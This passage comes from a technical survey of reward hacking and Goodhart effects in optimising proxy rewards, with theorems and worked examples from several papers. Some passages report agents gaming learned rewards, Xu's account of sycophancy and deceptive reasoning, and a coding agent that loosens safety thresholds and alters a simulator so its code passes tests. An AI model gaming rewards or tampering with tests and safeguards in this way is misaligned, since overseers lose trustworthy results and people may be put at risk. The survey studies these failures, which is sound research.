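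Collecting labels on outputs that the optimised policy is likely to produce helps reduce reward hacking. *How to post-train on a surrogate* tests this on clinical notes and a controlled sycophancy task, using expert or other ground-truth labels to correct the proxy before optimisation. Reward hacking persisted when the labels covered the base model's own outputs, but decreased when the labelled distribution gave more weight to outputs that a plausible optimised model might produce.

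The optimiser also affects where accuracy matters. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a greedy policy, which maximises the estimated reward, with a pessimistic one, which allows for uncertainty in the estimate. The guarantee for the greedy policy requires data that cover every policy it might choose, while the guarantee for the pessimistic policy requires data that cover only the optimal policy. However, pessimism is harder to implement.

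A proxy can also have a large raw error and still be safe to maximise. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values greatly but leaves its ranking of policies the same. They also note that a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. Their STARC distance compares two rewards after removing differences that don't affect the ranking. It gives both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret, whatever policy the optimiser chooses. An earlier distance, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), had a guarantee only for optimal policies. A small STARC distance is therefore a meaningful accuracy standard for a perfect optimiser, but computing it exactly requires the true reward throughout the environment.

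### Catastrophic proxies that pass the test

Cross and colleagues ask what can go wrong when training guarantees that a proxy is close but not identical to the true reward. They call a proxy *η-catastrophic* if optimising it leaves the expected true reward at or below η in the limit. This must hold for every optimiser that fits their definition, gradual or immediate, and for every starting distribution that includes all states. A proxy is *catastrophic* if it is η-catastrophic when η is the lowest true reward of any state.

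The first result concerns a finite world, where the true reward and the proxy both lie between 0 and 1 and training limits the share of states on which they differ. If no state has a true reward of 1, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever training allows even one wrong state. The proof constructs this proxy by giving the worst state a reward of 1 and keeping the true reward for every other state. A railway junction with 20 switches has more than a million configurations, so a proxy can be correct on 99.9999% of them and still be catastrophic.

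A proxy can make more errors before it becomes catastrophic if some states are perfect, meaning that their true reward is 1. If 50 of 1,000 states are perfect and there are at least three different levels of true reward, a catastrophic proxy needs 51 errors. It has to misjudge all 50 perfect states as well as the worst state, because otherwise some optimiser could settle on a perfect state.

Fewer errors can still do harm, depending on the optimiser. If the proxy wrongly scores only the worst state as 1, that state ties with the 50 perfect ones. A Boltzmann optimiser with a uniform start then ends up with an expected true reward of at least 0.98. An exact maximiser could end up in the worst state, depending on how it breaks the tie.

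Cross and colleagues prove that no amount of this kind of testing is enough in a continuous world. In their model, states are points in a cube, and the true and proxy rewards are continuous and range from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the probability of the two rewards differing by more than a tolerance α is below β. For every true reward and every α and β above zero, there is a catastrophic proxy that meets this guarantee.

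The proof builds one by adding a thin spike:

1. Take the true reward and trim its highest and lowest values slightly, by less than α, so that no ordinary state scores 1.
2. Choose a state with a true reward of 0 and add a narrow cone around it that rises to a proxy reward of 1 at its tip.
3. Add a similar cone elsewhere that goes down to 0, so that the proxy still covers the full range.
4. Make both cones narrow enough that the probability of sampling a state inside either one is below β.

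The proxy passes the test, but its only maximum is at a state with the lowest possible true reward.

An imperfect optimiser may put little probability on the spike until k is large. Suppose states are numbers from 0 to 1, the true reward equals the number, and the test requires accuracy to within 0.01 on 99.9% of states. A proxy with a spike of width 0.0001 at 0 passes. For a Boltzmann optimiser with a uniform start, the expected true reward is about 0.99 at k = 1,000. At about k = 2,350, half of the probability is in the spike, and by k = 4,000 the expected true reward is below 0.001.

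The third theorem concerns proxies that include every feature people care about but trade them off wrongly. It assumes that the true and proxy rewards are continuous and increase with every feature, and that the set of feasible feature levels is bounded. An η-catastrophic proxy then exists if and only if some state on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where improving one feature requires making another worse, has a true reward of η or less. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent that is rewarded for both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served, but gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

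In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, maximising a wrong proxy can do damage, but the damage is limited. The best total is 6.64, and the worst point on the frontier has a total of 4.25. A proxy that gives happiness 19 times the weight of beauty leads to that worst point, as would a proxy that left beauty out. If the proxy gives happiness only twice the weight of beauty, the total is 6.47, a loss of less than 3%. Complete catastrophe requires an unusual feasible set, one containing a state that is neither better nor worse in every respect than any other.

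All three results show only that catastrophic proxies can pass the tests. Cross and colleagues say their spiked proxy isn't particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people's values. Estimating the chance of a catastrophic proxy would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. They consider one that favours simple functions, but changing the formal language that defines simplicity could make the estimate as high or as low as one likes. The theorems therefore rule out a safety guarantee based on these tests alone, but they give no reason to think that a particular trained proxy is catastrophic.

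### When people reward the means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a more worrying case, in which an ordinary training method produces the bad proxy by itself. People often prefer a situation because of what they expect to follow from it, and a reward-learning method can wrongly treat that preference as enjoyment of the situation itself.

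The environment has three states. In the common state, the agent earns 0, and each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. It then reaches an intermediate state, the means, where it earns −1 and can either stay or move on. If it moves on, it reaches the goal, earns a large reward M, and returns to the common state. The best policy always moves on, while the worst stays in the intermediate state forever and earns an average of −1.

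Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01, and suppose that the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1. The average rewards then depend on how likely the agent is to stay in the intermediate state at each step:

| Probability of staying | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.991 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

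The policy that maximises the proxy earns the lowest possible true reward, and it beats the best policy by only 0.01 on the proxy. True reward falls close to its minimum only if the agent maximises the proxy almost exactly, and an agent that stays nine times out of ten still earns most of the available true reward.

Marklund and colleagues measure the mistake by how much the proxy mixes each state's *value* into its immediate reward. A state's value is its expected future reward relative to the average. In this example, mixing in about 2% is enough to make staying optimal under the proxy. They prove that any fixed degree of mixing leads to an average true reward of −1 once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

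They also show how the mixing can arise. A common method learns a reward from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour, under the assumption that people judge only the reward within each clip. Suppose people also consider what they expect to happen next. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Collecting more labels therefore doesn't correct the error. With ε at 0.01, maximising this learned reward leads to the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01.

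Something similar happened in practice in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key, but it learned to stay at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever the goal gives a high reward but is hard to revisit, and a low-reward step towards it is easy to repeat. But their theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state example, and they doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of reward and value.

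Designers can sometimes reward progress without changing the ranking of policies. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that this works if designers add credit when the agent enters a promising state and subtract it when the agent leaves, with an adjustment for discounting. The agent then gains nothing by waiting halfway.

### Near ties

In the three-state example, changing the proxy reward of the intermediate state from 0.98 to 1 moves the exact maximiser from the best policy to the worst. Xu (2025) explains this sensitivity in *The Policy Cliff*. A small change in the reward function changes the highest total reward available from each action by at most 1/(1 − γ) times as much, where γ is the discount factor. But when two actions tie for the highest total, an arbitrarily small change can make either one the only optimum, and the policy jumps. The policy does not jump where the best action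 is unique and remains so under small changes.

Xu also proves that a softened policy, which applies the Boltzmann formula at pressure k to each action's total reward, doesn't change abruptly when rewards change slightly. If no reward changes by more than d, the probability of any set of actions in a given state changes by at most k·d / (2(1 − γ)).

An example with only two options shows the difference. Option A has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0.50. Option B has a true reward of 0, and its proxy reward rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Both options start with equal probability.

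| Policy | Expected true reward when B scores 0.49 | Expected true reward when B scores 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Softened, k = 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Softened, k = 100 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Softened, k = 1,000 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| Exact maximiser | 1 | 0 |

At k = 1,000 the softened policy is still mathematically continuous, but in practice it is indistinguishable from the exact maximiser. At k = 10 it is stable because it hardly uses the proxy, so it chooses the worse option almost half the time even when the proxy ranks the options correctly.

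A jump between near ties does little harm if the proxy is accurate. If the proxy were within 0.01 of the true reward for both options, choosing the wrong one would lower the true reward by at most 0.02. The jump is harmful here because the proxy is wrong by about 0.5 on each option, an error that can't be detected from the near tie.

Xu uses the theory to explain sycophancy and deceptive reasoning in language models, mostly by reinterpreting other researchers' experiments. These explanations are plausible, but the theorem about jumps applies to exact maximisers. Developers commonly train language models with a KL penalty, so the ideal result of training is a softened policy. If a small change in reward causes a sudden change in such a model's behaviour, the more likely causes are a very weak penalty or the training process.

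## How much information would a safe objective need?

Cross and colleagues show that a catastrophic proxy can pass a strict test, but not how likely training is to produce one. Marklund and colleagues' means-and-ends example gives one way this could happen. In March 2026, they took another approach and asked how much a proxy must convey about the true reward before an extremely capable agent can safely maximise it, which they answered with a minimum number of bits. They argue that this number is astronomical in practice, so a capable enough agent with a fixed objective will tend to cause a catastrophe.

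In one example, a coding agent is trying to reduce power outages. Some outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A designer can rule out any one failure like this after noticing it, but the March paper argues that there are far too many to list in advance.

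### An agent that knows everything except what people want

In the March model, an outcome is everything that happens after the agent starts work. The true reward and the proxy both score outcomes, and the designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent is a perfect optimiser. It knows exactly how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

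The model uses four quantities:

- *Contemporary value* is the expected true reward of the best policy that someone could choose without any specific information about the environment or the true reward.
- *Primordial value* is the expected true reward when the agent maximises the best proxy that someone could write without any information about the true reward.
- The *safety threshold* is the lowest average true reward that the designer will accept. It lies between the other two values.
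- The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible.

Choosing a policy at random could be much safer than choosing a goal at random. Suppose an agent could bring about any of 1,000 outcomes. Ten are safe and have a true reward of 1, and the other 990 have a true reward of 0. Suppose also that 90% of the available policies lead to a safe outcome, because the world is already in good shape and most actions hardly change it. A random policy then earns 0.9 on average. An agent that exactly maximises a random score is equally likely to pick any of the 1,000 outcomes, so it earns 0.01 on average.

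The model treats the true reward as random, although designers presumably have some idea of what they want. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) justify this by assuming that designers could write down their preferences completely if they had enough time. Until designers do so, they are uncertain what the finished specification would be. The bits in the theorem measure how much of this uncertainty the proxy removes.

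### The lower bound

The *mutual information* between the true reward and the proxy is the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. Let t be the safety threshold, a the highest attainability of any outcome, and m the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that goes with it. For the agent's average true reward to reach t, the theorem requires

mutual information ≥ (1/a) · [ t·log₂(t/m) + (1 − t)·log₂((1 − t)/(1 − m)) ]

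The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence, in bits, between two Bernoulli variables that equal 1 with probability t and m respectively. The half standard deviation in m allows for negative rewards. If rewards can't be negative, the proof works with m equal to the primordial value alone.

The theorem assumes that t is at least m, that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the range of results the agent can achieve is independent of the true reward.

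A special case in the March paper shows where the two factors come from. Each outcome is either safe, with reward 1, or unsafe, with reward 0. A fraction m of the outcomes are safe, and each outcome is attainable with probability a, independently of the others. If 1/a is a whole number L, we can generate the same mix of environments by dealing each outcome at random into one of L piles, then picking one pile at random and treating its outcomes as the attainable ones.

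The agent knows which pile came up and takes the outcome in it with the highest proxy reward. The designer had to write the proxy before the draw, so the probability that a pile's top scorer is safe, averaged over all L piles, has to be at least t. Without information about the true reward, each top scorer would be safe with probability m. Raising that probability to t takes at least the number of bits given by the expression in square brackets. Learning about one pile reveals nothing about another, so the bits needed for each of the L piles add up. Because KL divergence is convex, the total is smallest when the designer splits the bits evenly across the piles rather than concentrating them on a few.

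The factor 1/a therefore arises because the designer has to plan for every contingency, identifying safe outcomes in all L piles even though the agent will use only one.

The bound is only a necessary condition, so a proxy can contain far more information than the minimum and still lead to disaster. Because the theorem limits only the average, a proxy with less information than the minimum can still work in some environments.

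### How large is the number?

The values used here are illustrative and aren't from the March paper. If the safety threshold is 0.5, the primordial term m is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a billion, each pile requires 2.33 bits. The total is then about 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 0.3 gigabytes, which would be a lot to write by hand but would fit easily on a phone.

The total changes with the share of outcomes that are safe. The threshold and the attainability are the same in every row:

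| Share of outcomes that are safe | Bits per pile | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.74 | 0.09 gigabytes |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.29 gigabytes |
| 1 in a million | 8.97 | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 165 | 21 gigabytes |
| 1 in 2^(1 billion) | 500 million | 62,500 terabytes |
| 1 in 2^(8 trillion) | 4 trillion | 500 million terabytes |

The last row is close to the March paper's coding agent example. The paper suggests that specifying a single outcome, with all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes. It also suggests that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, and calls the total amount of information "prohibitive".

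But ensuring that an outcome is safe can take far less information than describing it completely. The March paper itself shows that it takes about log2(1/p) bits, where p is the fraction of outcomes that are safe. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, identifying a safe one takes under seven bits, even if its full description fills a terabyte. Ensuring safety would take close to a terabyte only if hardly any of the possible terabyte-long histories were safe.

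Safe histories could be very rare. If a history is safe only when every kilobyte is right, and each kilobyte independently has a one-half chance of being right, then a terabyte-long history has a one in 2^(1 billion) chance of being safe, as in the fifth row. But if most mistakes are harmless or can be fixed, safe histories are much more common. The theorem takes their rarity as an input and provides no way to estimate it.

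Attainability matters even more over ordinary ranges, because the bound is inversely proportional to it. If one outcome in a hundred is safe and the highest attainability is one in a thousand, the minimum is 2,330 bits, or less than 300 bytes.

Whether 0.3 gigabytes is prohibitive also depends on where the information comes from. A label saying which of two responses is better carries at most one bit, so a designer relying on labels alone would need at least 2.3 billion of them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), whose scaling law in preference data comes from a similar model, used at most 300,000. But a proxy built on a language model also contains whatever the model learned about human preferences from its training text. That text is much larger than 0.3 gigabytes, though nobody knows how much of the relevant information it contains.

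*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) examines how much information human feedback can supply. It treats a person giving feedback as a communication channel that can carry a limited number of bits, because people have to turn their values into judgements and then express those judgements. In the simplest version, a system has to work out which of M equally likely targets the person has in mind. If the channel carries C bits, the probability of error is at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂M. With 1,024 targets and four bits, the system is wrong at least half the time.

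Cao concludes that more labels alone can't overcome this limit. That holds in the model because the system gets only one message about each target. If people could answer more questions about the same target, and thought about it afresh each time, the information would accumulate.

### Does every outcome need its own judgement?

The most restrictive assumption is that rewards are independent across outcomes. Under this assumption, learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about an almost identical one. The true reward in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender violates it, because that reward is the sum of four features. A designer can specify the reward of every possible outcome by stating that rule in one short sentence.

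The March paper acknowledges the problem and proves a second version of the theorem. This version sorts outcomes into known groups, called cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, but *a* is now the highest attainability of any cell.

A cell is at least as attainable as any outcome in it, so the new bound is never higher than the old one. The number of cells also limits the bound. Whatever the agent does, it ends up in some cell, so the attainabilities of all the cells must add up to at least one. For none of them to exceed one in a billion, there must be at least a billion cells. So the illustrative figure of 2.3 billion bits requires at least a billion separate questions about what people value, where the answer to one gives no clue to any other. Thirty yes-or-no features can produce a billion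 combinations, but if each feature simply adds to or subtracts from the reward, the designer needs to specify only thirty numbers.

The March paper argues that generalisation is unlikely to help much. It considers a deterministic environment in which either all the outcomes in a cell are attainable or none are. The cell is then no more attainable than each outcome in it, and the bound doesn't fall.

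This argument depends heavily on how attainability varies within a cell. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. If they are attainable only together, the cell's attainability is also one in a billion. If they are attainable independently, the chance that at least one is attainable is about one in a thousand. With m still at 0.01, the bound is 2.3 billion bits in the first case and 2,330 in the second. Real outcomes probably fall between these extremes, because whatever makes one outcome impossible often, but not always, rules out similar ones.

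The assumption that the agent's options have nothing to do with human values is also doubtful. People have long used locks, circuit breakers and laws to make bad outcomes harder to reach. If some of these barriers would hold against a very capable agent, the attainable outcomes are better than a random selection, and the theorem doesn't apply as stated.

### Asking again later

The designer in the March model writes the objective once, before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. In the special case, this timing explains the entire factor of a billion. If the designer could wait for the draw and then give the agent information about the attainable pile, the minimum would fall from 2.3 billion bits to 2.3 bits.

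The March paper limits its theorem to objectives fixed in advance and recommends studying agents that keep learning what people want. Such an agent could receive feedback from a designer while it acts, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, or learn about people's preferences from the environment.

Updating a proxy can also reduce true performance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tested a standard method that collects new preferences during training and updates the learned reward. True performance fell after some updates and recovered after others. In one task, the agent earned true reward only the first time it watered each tomato. After 1,800 preferences, the learned reward was given for every entry into a square with a tomato, so the agent kept returning to a single square instead of watering all the tomatoes. The repair method the paper proposes didn't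 have this problem in the same experiments.

The assumption that the agent knows its environment completely and maximises exactly is just as important. Developers often stop reinforcement learning early and then deploy a frozen model, whose parameters no longer change. The March paper accepts that such a model doesn't explicitly maximise an objective over outcomes when people use it. Some researchers worry that it might behave as if it did, and the paper leaves open when frozen models are safe.

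### Goldilocks' law

The March paper also has a more hopeful theorem, Goldilocks' law, which assumes finitely many policies and outcomes. The optimiser starts by choosing at random among all the policies tied for best before anyone has specific information, so it starts at the contemporary value. It then follows the Boltzmann formula, with pressure k applied to each policy's expected proxy reward.

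If there is some chance that these starting policies differ in true value, then for any positive information budget, some proxy within the budget and some positive pressure give an expected true reward higher than the current value.

To prove this, the paper constructs a proxy equal to c times the true reward plus independent random noise. Making c small enough satisfies any information budget. When the pressure first rises above zero, the noise has no effect on average, so the expected true reward rises at a positive rate equal to c times the average variance in true value among the starting policies.

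The law guarantees a gain only for *some* proxy at *some* pressure. If the proxy were the true reward multiplied by −1, even the slightest pressure would lower the expected true reward. The guaranteed gain may also be tiny. In the example with 1,000 attainable outcomes, the variance among policies is 0.09. If there are a trillion possible outcomes, attainability is one in a billion. If the proxy also conveys one bit spread evenly over all the possible outcomes, c is about 0.00001, and the expected true reward initially rises by about 0.000001 per unit of pressure. A better-designed proxy might achieve more with the same bit.

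The law establishes only that there is a gain, although the name suggests a curve that rises and then falls. The fall comes from the lower bound, which implies that an agent that exactly maximises a proxy with too little information ends up below the safety threshold on average.

The two results join into one curve only if the policies that were tied for best include one that maximises the proxy over all policies. The optimiser in Goldilocks' law can choose only among those tied policies, since every other policy starts with a probability of zero, so without this condition it would not approach the perfect optimiser. The condition holds when every policy looks equally good in advance, as in the example with 1,000 outcomes. Even then, neither theorem gives the pressure at which the true reward peaks.

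The March paper recommends limiting optimisation pressure by keeping the policy close to the reference policy or stopping training early, but notes that this also limits how much good a system can do.

### When does a poor outcome become a catastrophe?

Suppose the best policy would earn 100 and the agent earns 40, so its regret is 60. If people would have had 10 without the agent, they now have four times as much. If they would have had 90, the agent has destroyed more than half of that. Regret is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on what would have happened without the agent.

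Comparing the agent with the worst possible policy doesn't solve this problem. Marklund and colleagues argue that the worst case describes a malicious agent, whereas most concern about misalignment is about agents that do harm as a side effect. Their analogy is people cutting down a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals, though deliberately torturing them would be far worse.

Their November definition therefore uses two other reference points. *Baseline value* is the expected true reward if nobody deploys the agent. *Orthogonal value* is the expected true reward of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Formally, this course of events is a random sequence of states, independent of the true reward, whose distribution has the shortest description in a given programming language.

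Performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value)

If the orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline is 90, an agent that earns 40 has lost about 56% of the difference between the two, so its performance is η-catastrophic for every η up to about 0.56. A larger η therefore means a worse outcome here, the reverse of Cross and colleagues' definition.

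Marklund and colleagues illustrate the new definition with the block-building game Minecraft. A player who has spent a long time building a city considers deploying an AI assistant to help. A short program can fill the whole world with random blocks or with only air. Either would destroy the city, so the orthogonal value is far below the baseline. It is still far above the worst case, which a very short program is unlikely to produce by accident. For a designer with a phobia of spiders, the worst case might be a city of giant spider-shaped buildings.

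This argument is informal and depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the simplest state could be the player's ideal city. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological but leave open whether there is a deeper reason why simple states tend to be bad.

The new definition replaces an earlier reference point, roughly the result of a maximally competent agent pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. Marklund and colleagues say they used it in an early version of the March work but now consider it problematic, because it depends on what such an agent is likely to achieve. If 600 of the 1,000 attainable outcomes were safe, an agent maximising a random score would earn 0.6 on average, which would be hard to call catastrophic.

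The definition of orthogonal value doesn't involve an optimiser, so the claim that maximising a bad proxy leads to catastrophe is no longer part of the definition and has to be proved. A designer could, for example, set the safety threshold halfway between the baseline and orthogonal values. The March bound would then give the amount of information needed to stay above the threshold, but only if the threshold is at least as high as the primordial term. If it is lower, the theorem requires no information.

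The definition also averages over everything the designer is uncertain about. Suppose the baseline is 1 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent with a 99% chance of raising the true reward to 1.1 and a 1% chance of reducing it to 0 has an expected true reward of 1.089. That is above the baseline, so under this definition its performance isn't catastrophic to any degree, even though the true reward could fall to 0.

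## Does the shape of the proxy's error decide the limit?

The catastrophic proxies described so far, such as the one at the railway junction, are wrong in exactly the place where it matters most. Errors that come from noisy labels or limited data may not be so badly placed. A common way to model them is to write the proxy reward of a response as

U = V + X

where V is the true reward and X is a random error. If X is independent of V, the effect of strong selection depends mostly on how quickly large errors become rare.

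### Normal errors and the optimiser's curse

Suppose that V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and X is normal with mean 0 and variance s². Among responses with proxy reward u, the probability density of V is proportional to

exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(u − v)²/(2s²))

The left factor measures how common a true reward of v is, and the right factor measures how common the necessary error of u − v is. The product is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives v = (u − v)/s², and therefore

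E[V | U = u] = u/(1 + s²)

Half of any score is error when s² = 1, as in the earlier example of responses scoring 4 and 6, and four fifths is error when s² = 4. The table shows results for s² = 4 under *best-of-n*, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

| Responses drawn | Proxy reward of the chosen response | Its true reward | True reward of the best response drawn |
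|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.61 | 1.72 | 3.85 |

The proxy increasingly overstates the true reward, with the gap growing from 2.8 to 6.9, but there is no over-optimisation because the true reward never stops rising.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this disappointment the *optimiser's curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Even if each option's estimate is right on average, the highest estimate is too high on average. For example, if three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a standard normal error, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The person choosing that option still loses nothing, because all three are worth the same.

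Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards its prior expectation, which here means dividing it by 1 + s². If s² is the same for every option, shrinking leaves the ranking unchanged. If s² varies, the curse can cause a real loss. For example, maximising the raw score picks an option that scores 4 with an error variance of 3 over one that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.5, even though the first has an expected true reward of 1 and the second has an expected true reward of 2.

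### Why a heavy tail changes the answer

An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. To see why this matters, suppose that one response in ten is good, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. A good response needs an error of u − 1 to score u, and a bad one needs an error of u. If f is the density of the error, the odds that a response scoring u is good are therefore

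(1/9) · f(u − 1)/f(u)

For a normal error with variance 1, the ratio f(u − 1)/f(u) is e^(u − 1/2), which grows without limit as u increases. For an error with density proportional to e^(−|x|), which has exponential tails, the ratio is e at every score from 1 upwards. For a power-law error, the ratio shrinks towards 1. The power-law column below uses Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density falls as 1/x⁴ for large x.

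| Proxy reward | Average true reward, normal error | Exponential tails | Power-law tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Without any selection, the average is 0.10. With power-law errors, it peaks at 0.26, at a score of about 2.3, and then falls back to 0.10 as the score rises. An error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of whether the response is good.

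The same thing happens when the true reward V has no upper limit but has a much lighter tail than the error. If V is standard normal, it exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ responses, while the power-law error exceeds 20 about once in 7,000. A total of 20 therefore almost always consists of an error close to 20 and an ordinary true reward. If the error is also standard normal, a total of 10 is about 70 billion times more likely to be 5 + 5 than 10 + 0, so selecting for a high total also selects for high V.

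When the proxy's error is independent of the true reward, selection may fail to raise the average true reward, but it can't lower it. If two responses have the same error, the one with the higher true reward also has the higher proxy reward. A rule that favours higher proxy rewards can therefore only make better responses more likely to be chosen. So this model can produce over-optimisation, but it can't meet the threshold for reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires the true reward to fall below the reference policy's.

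### Large proxy gains at almost no distance

The same contrast between tails appears when training penalises KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) first prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have a mean above any target M while its KL divergence from the original is below any positive ε.

Their proof picks a high threshold t, raises the total probability of outcomes above t to c/t, and scales down everything else to compensate. Outcomes above t are worth more than t, so they add at least c to the mean. If F(t) is the original probability of exceeding t, the KL cost is at most about

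(c/t) · ln(1/F(t))

For a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t rises.

If the proxy reward follows the power-law distribution from the table and c is 10, the shift raises the mean from 0 to about 15 at any high threshold t. At t = 100, 10% of responses must be above the threshold, and the KL divergence is 1.05 nats. At t = 1,000, the figures are 1% and 0.15 nats, and at t = 1,000,000 they are one response in 100,000 and 0.0003 nats. If c also grows slowly with t, the mean goes to infinity while the KL divergence still goes to zero.

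Kwa and colleagues extend this to language models. A model generates a response one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so one can reweight whole responses by their reward and work out the token probabilities that produce the new distribution. They also prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference policy can't have a much higher true reward. Together, these results imply that some policies have an enormous proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and a true reward no better than the starting point. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, although it means only that optimisation fails to improve the true reward.

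None of this requires the error to be independent of the true reward. But the result shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow during training, in which case the true reward might grow too. We can't use the Boltzmann formula to find out which happens, because a heavy tail makes its normalising constant Zₖ infinite at every k above zero. The penalised objective then has no optimum, since for any policy there is another that scores higher.

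The encouraging theorem for light tails does need independence, and the Boltzmann formula shows why. The weight on each response is

exp(kU) = exp(kV) · exp(kX)

If V and X are independent, the two factors separate, and the true reward has the same distribution as if training had optimised V at pressure k. The error only adds to the KL divergence. In the normal example, the expected true reward is k for every s², the expected error is k·s², and the KL divergence is k²(1 + s²)/2. As the penalty weakens, k grows without bound, and so does the expected true reward.

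The theorem as stated covers every light-tailed error, which is slightly too broad. An error with tails like e^(−x) is light-tailed, but it makes Zₖ infinite for k ≥ 1, so no optimal policy exists there. If the true reward is standard normal, its expected value under the optimal policy approaches 1 as k approaches 1. The theorem's conclusion holds when the error's tails are thinner than every exponential.

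Two further theorems replace the KL penalty with a cut-off, keeping only responses whose proxy reward is at least t. Both assume independence:

- If the error has a sufficiently regular heavy tail, and the true reward's tail is enough lighter, the average true reward returns to its unselected level as t rises.
- If errors above t + 1 become vanishingly rare compared with errors above t, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward goes to infinity.

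### Weak, strong and benign

El-Mhamdi and Hoang go by the correlation between proxy and true reward among the top scorers, and Majka and El-Mhamdi mainly by the average true reward, so their labels for the independent cases differ:

| Independent distributions | Average true reward as the cut-off rises | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward and error both normal | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
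| True reward uniform from 0 to 1, exponential error | Rises, then stays level | Weak | Weak |
| True reward uniform from 0 to 1, power-law error | Rises, then falls back to its starting level | Strong | Weak |

The normal case shows why a vanishing correlation can be harmless. With both variances equal to 1, the correlation between proxy and true reward falls from 0.71 among all responses to 0.30 among the top 1% by proxy reward, so the proxy ranks those top responses poorly. But their average true reward is still 1.88, compared with 0 for all responses.

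With an exponential error, the true reward levels off at a value that depends on the size of the error. That value is 0.90 if the error averages 0.1, but 0.58 if it averages 1, barely better than the 0.5 that random choice would give.

A power-law error makes the correlation negative because responses that need a larger error to pass the cut-off overshoot it by more on average. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the error's density falls as x^(−3.5), and errors above a given threshold exceed it by two-thirds of the threshold on average. With a cut-off of 10, responses worth 0 need an error of at least 10, and those that pass score 16.7 on average. Responses worth 1 need an error of only 9, and those that pass average 16, which is lower than the average for the worse responses.

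These labels describe the limit but give little information about when harm starts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider errors whose standard deviation is 1/256 of the true reward's. For a power-law error and a true reward between 0 and 1, they expect selection to become harmful when it keeps roughly one option in 256. If the true reward also has a power-law tail, but a thinner one than the error's, they find that harm begins only at about one in four million. If the true reward has the heavier tail, very high scores mostly reflect very high true rewards, and the correlation approaches 1.

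They also report a stranger curve for a lognormal error, in which the true reward rises, falls and then rises above its earlier peak. They are cautious about the numerical calculations behind it. Even if the second rise is real, the true reward must eventually return to its starting level, because a lognormal tail is heavy enough for Kwa and colleagues' cut-off theorem to apply.

### When the error depends on the true reward

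A scorer's mistakes are unlikely to be independent of quality. Confident nonsense may fool a reward model more often than a dull correct answer does, for example. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore drop the independence assumption, beginning with a true reward and an error that are jointly normal. If a is the variance of the true reward, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, then at a high cut-off m

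E[V | U > m] ≈ m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

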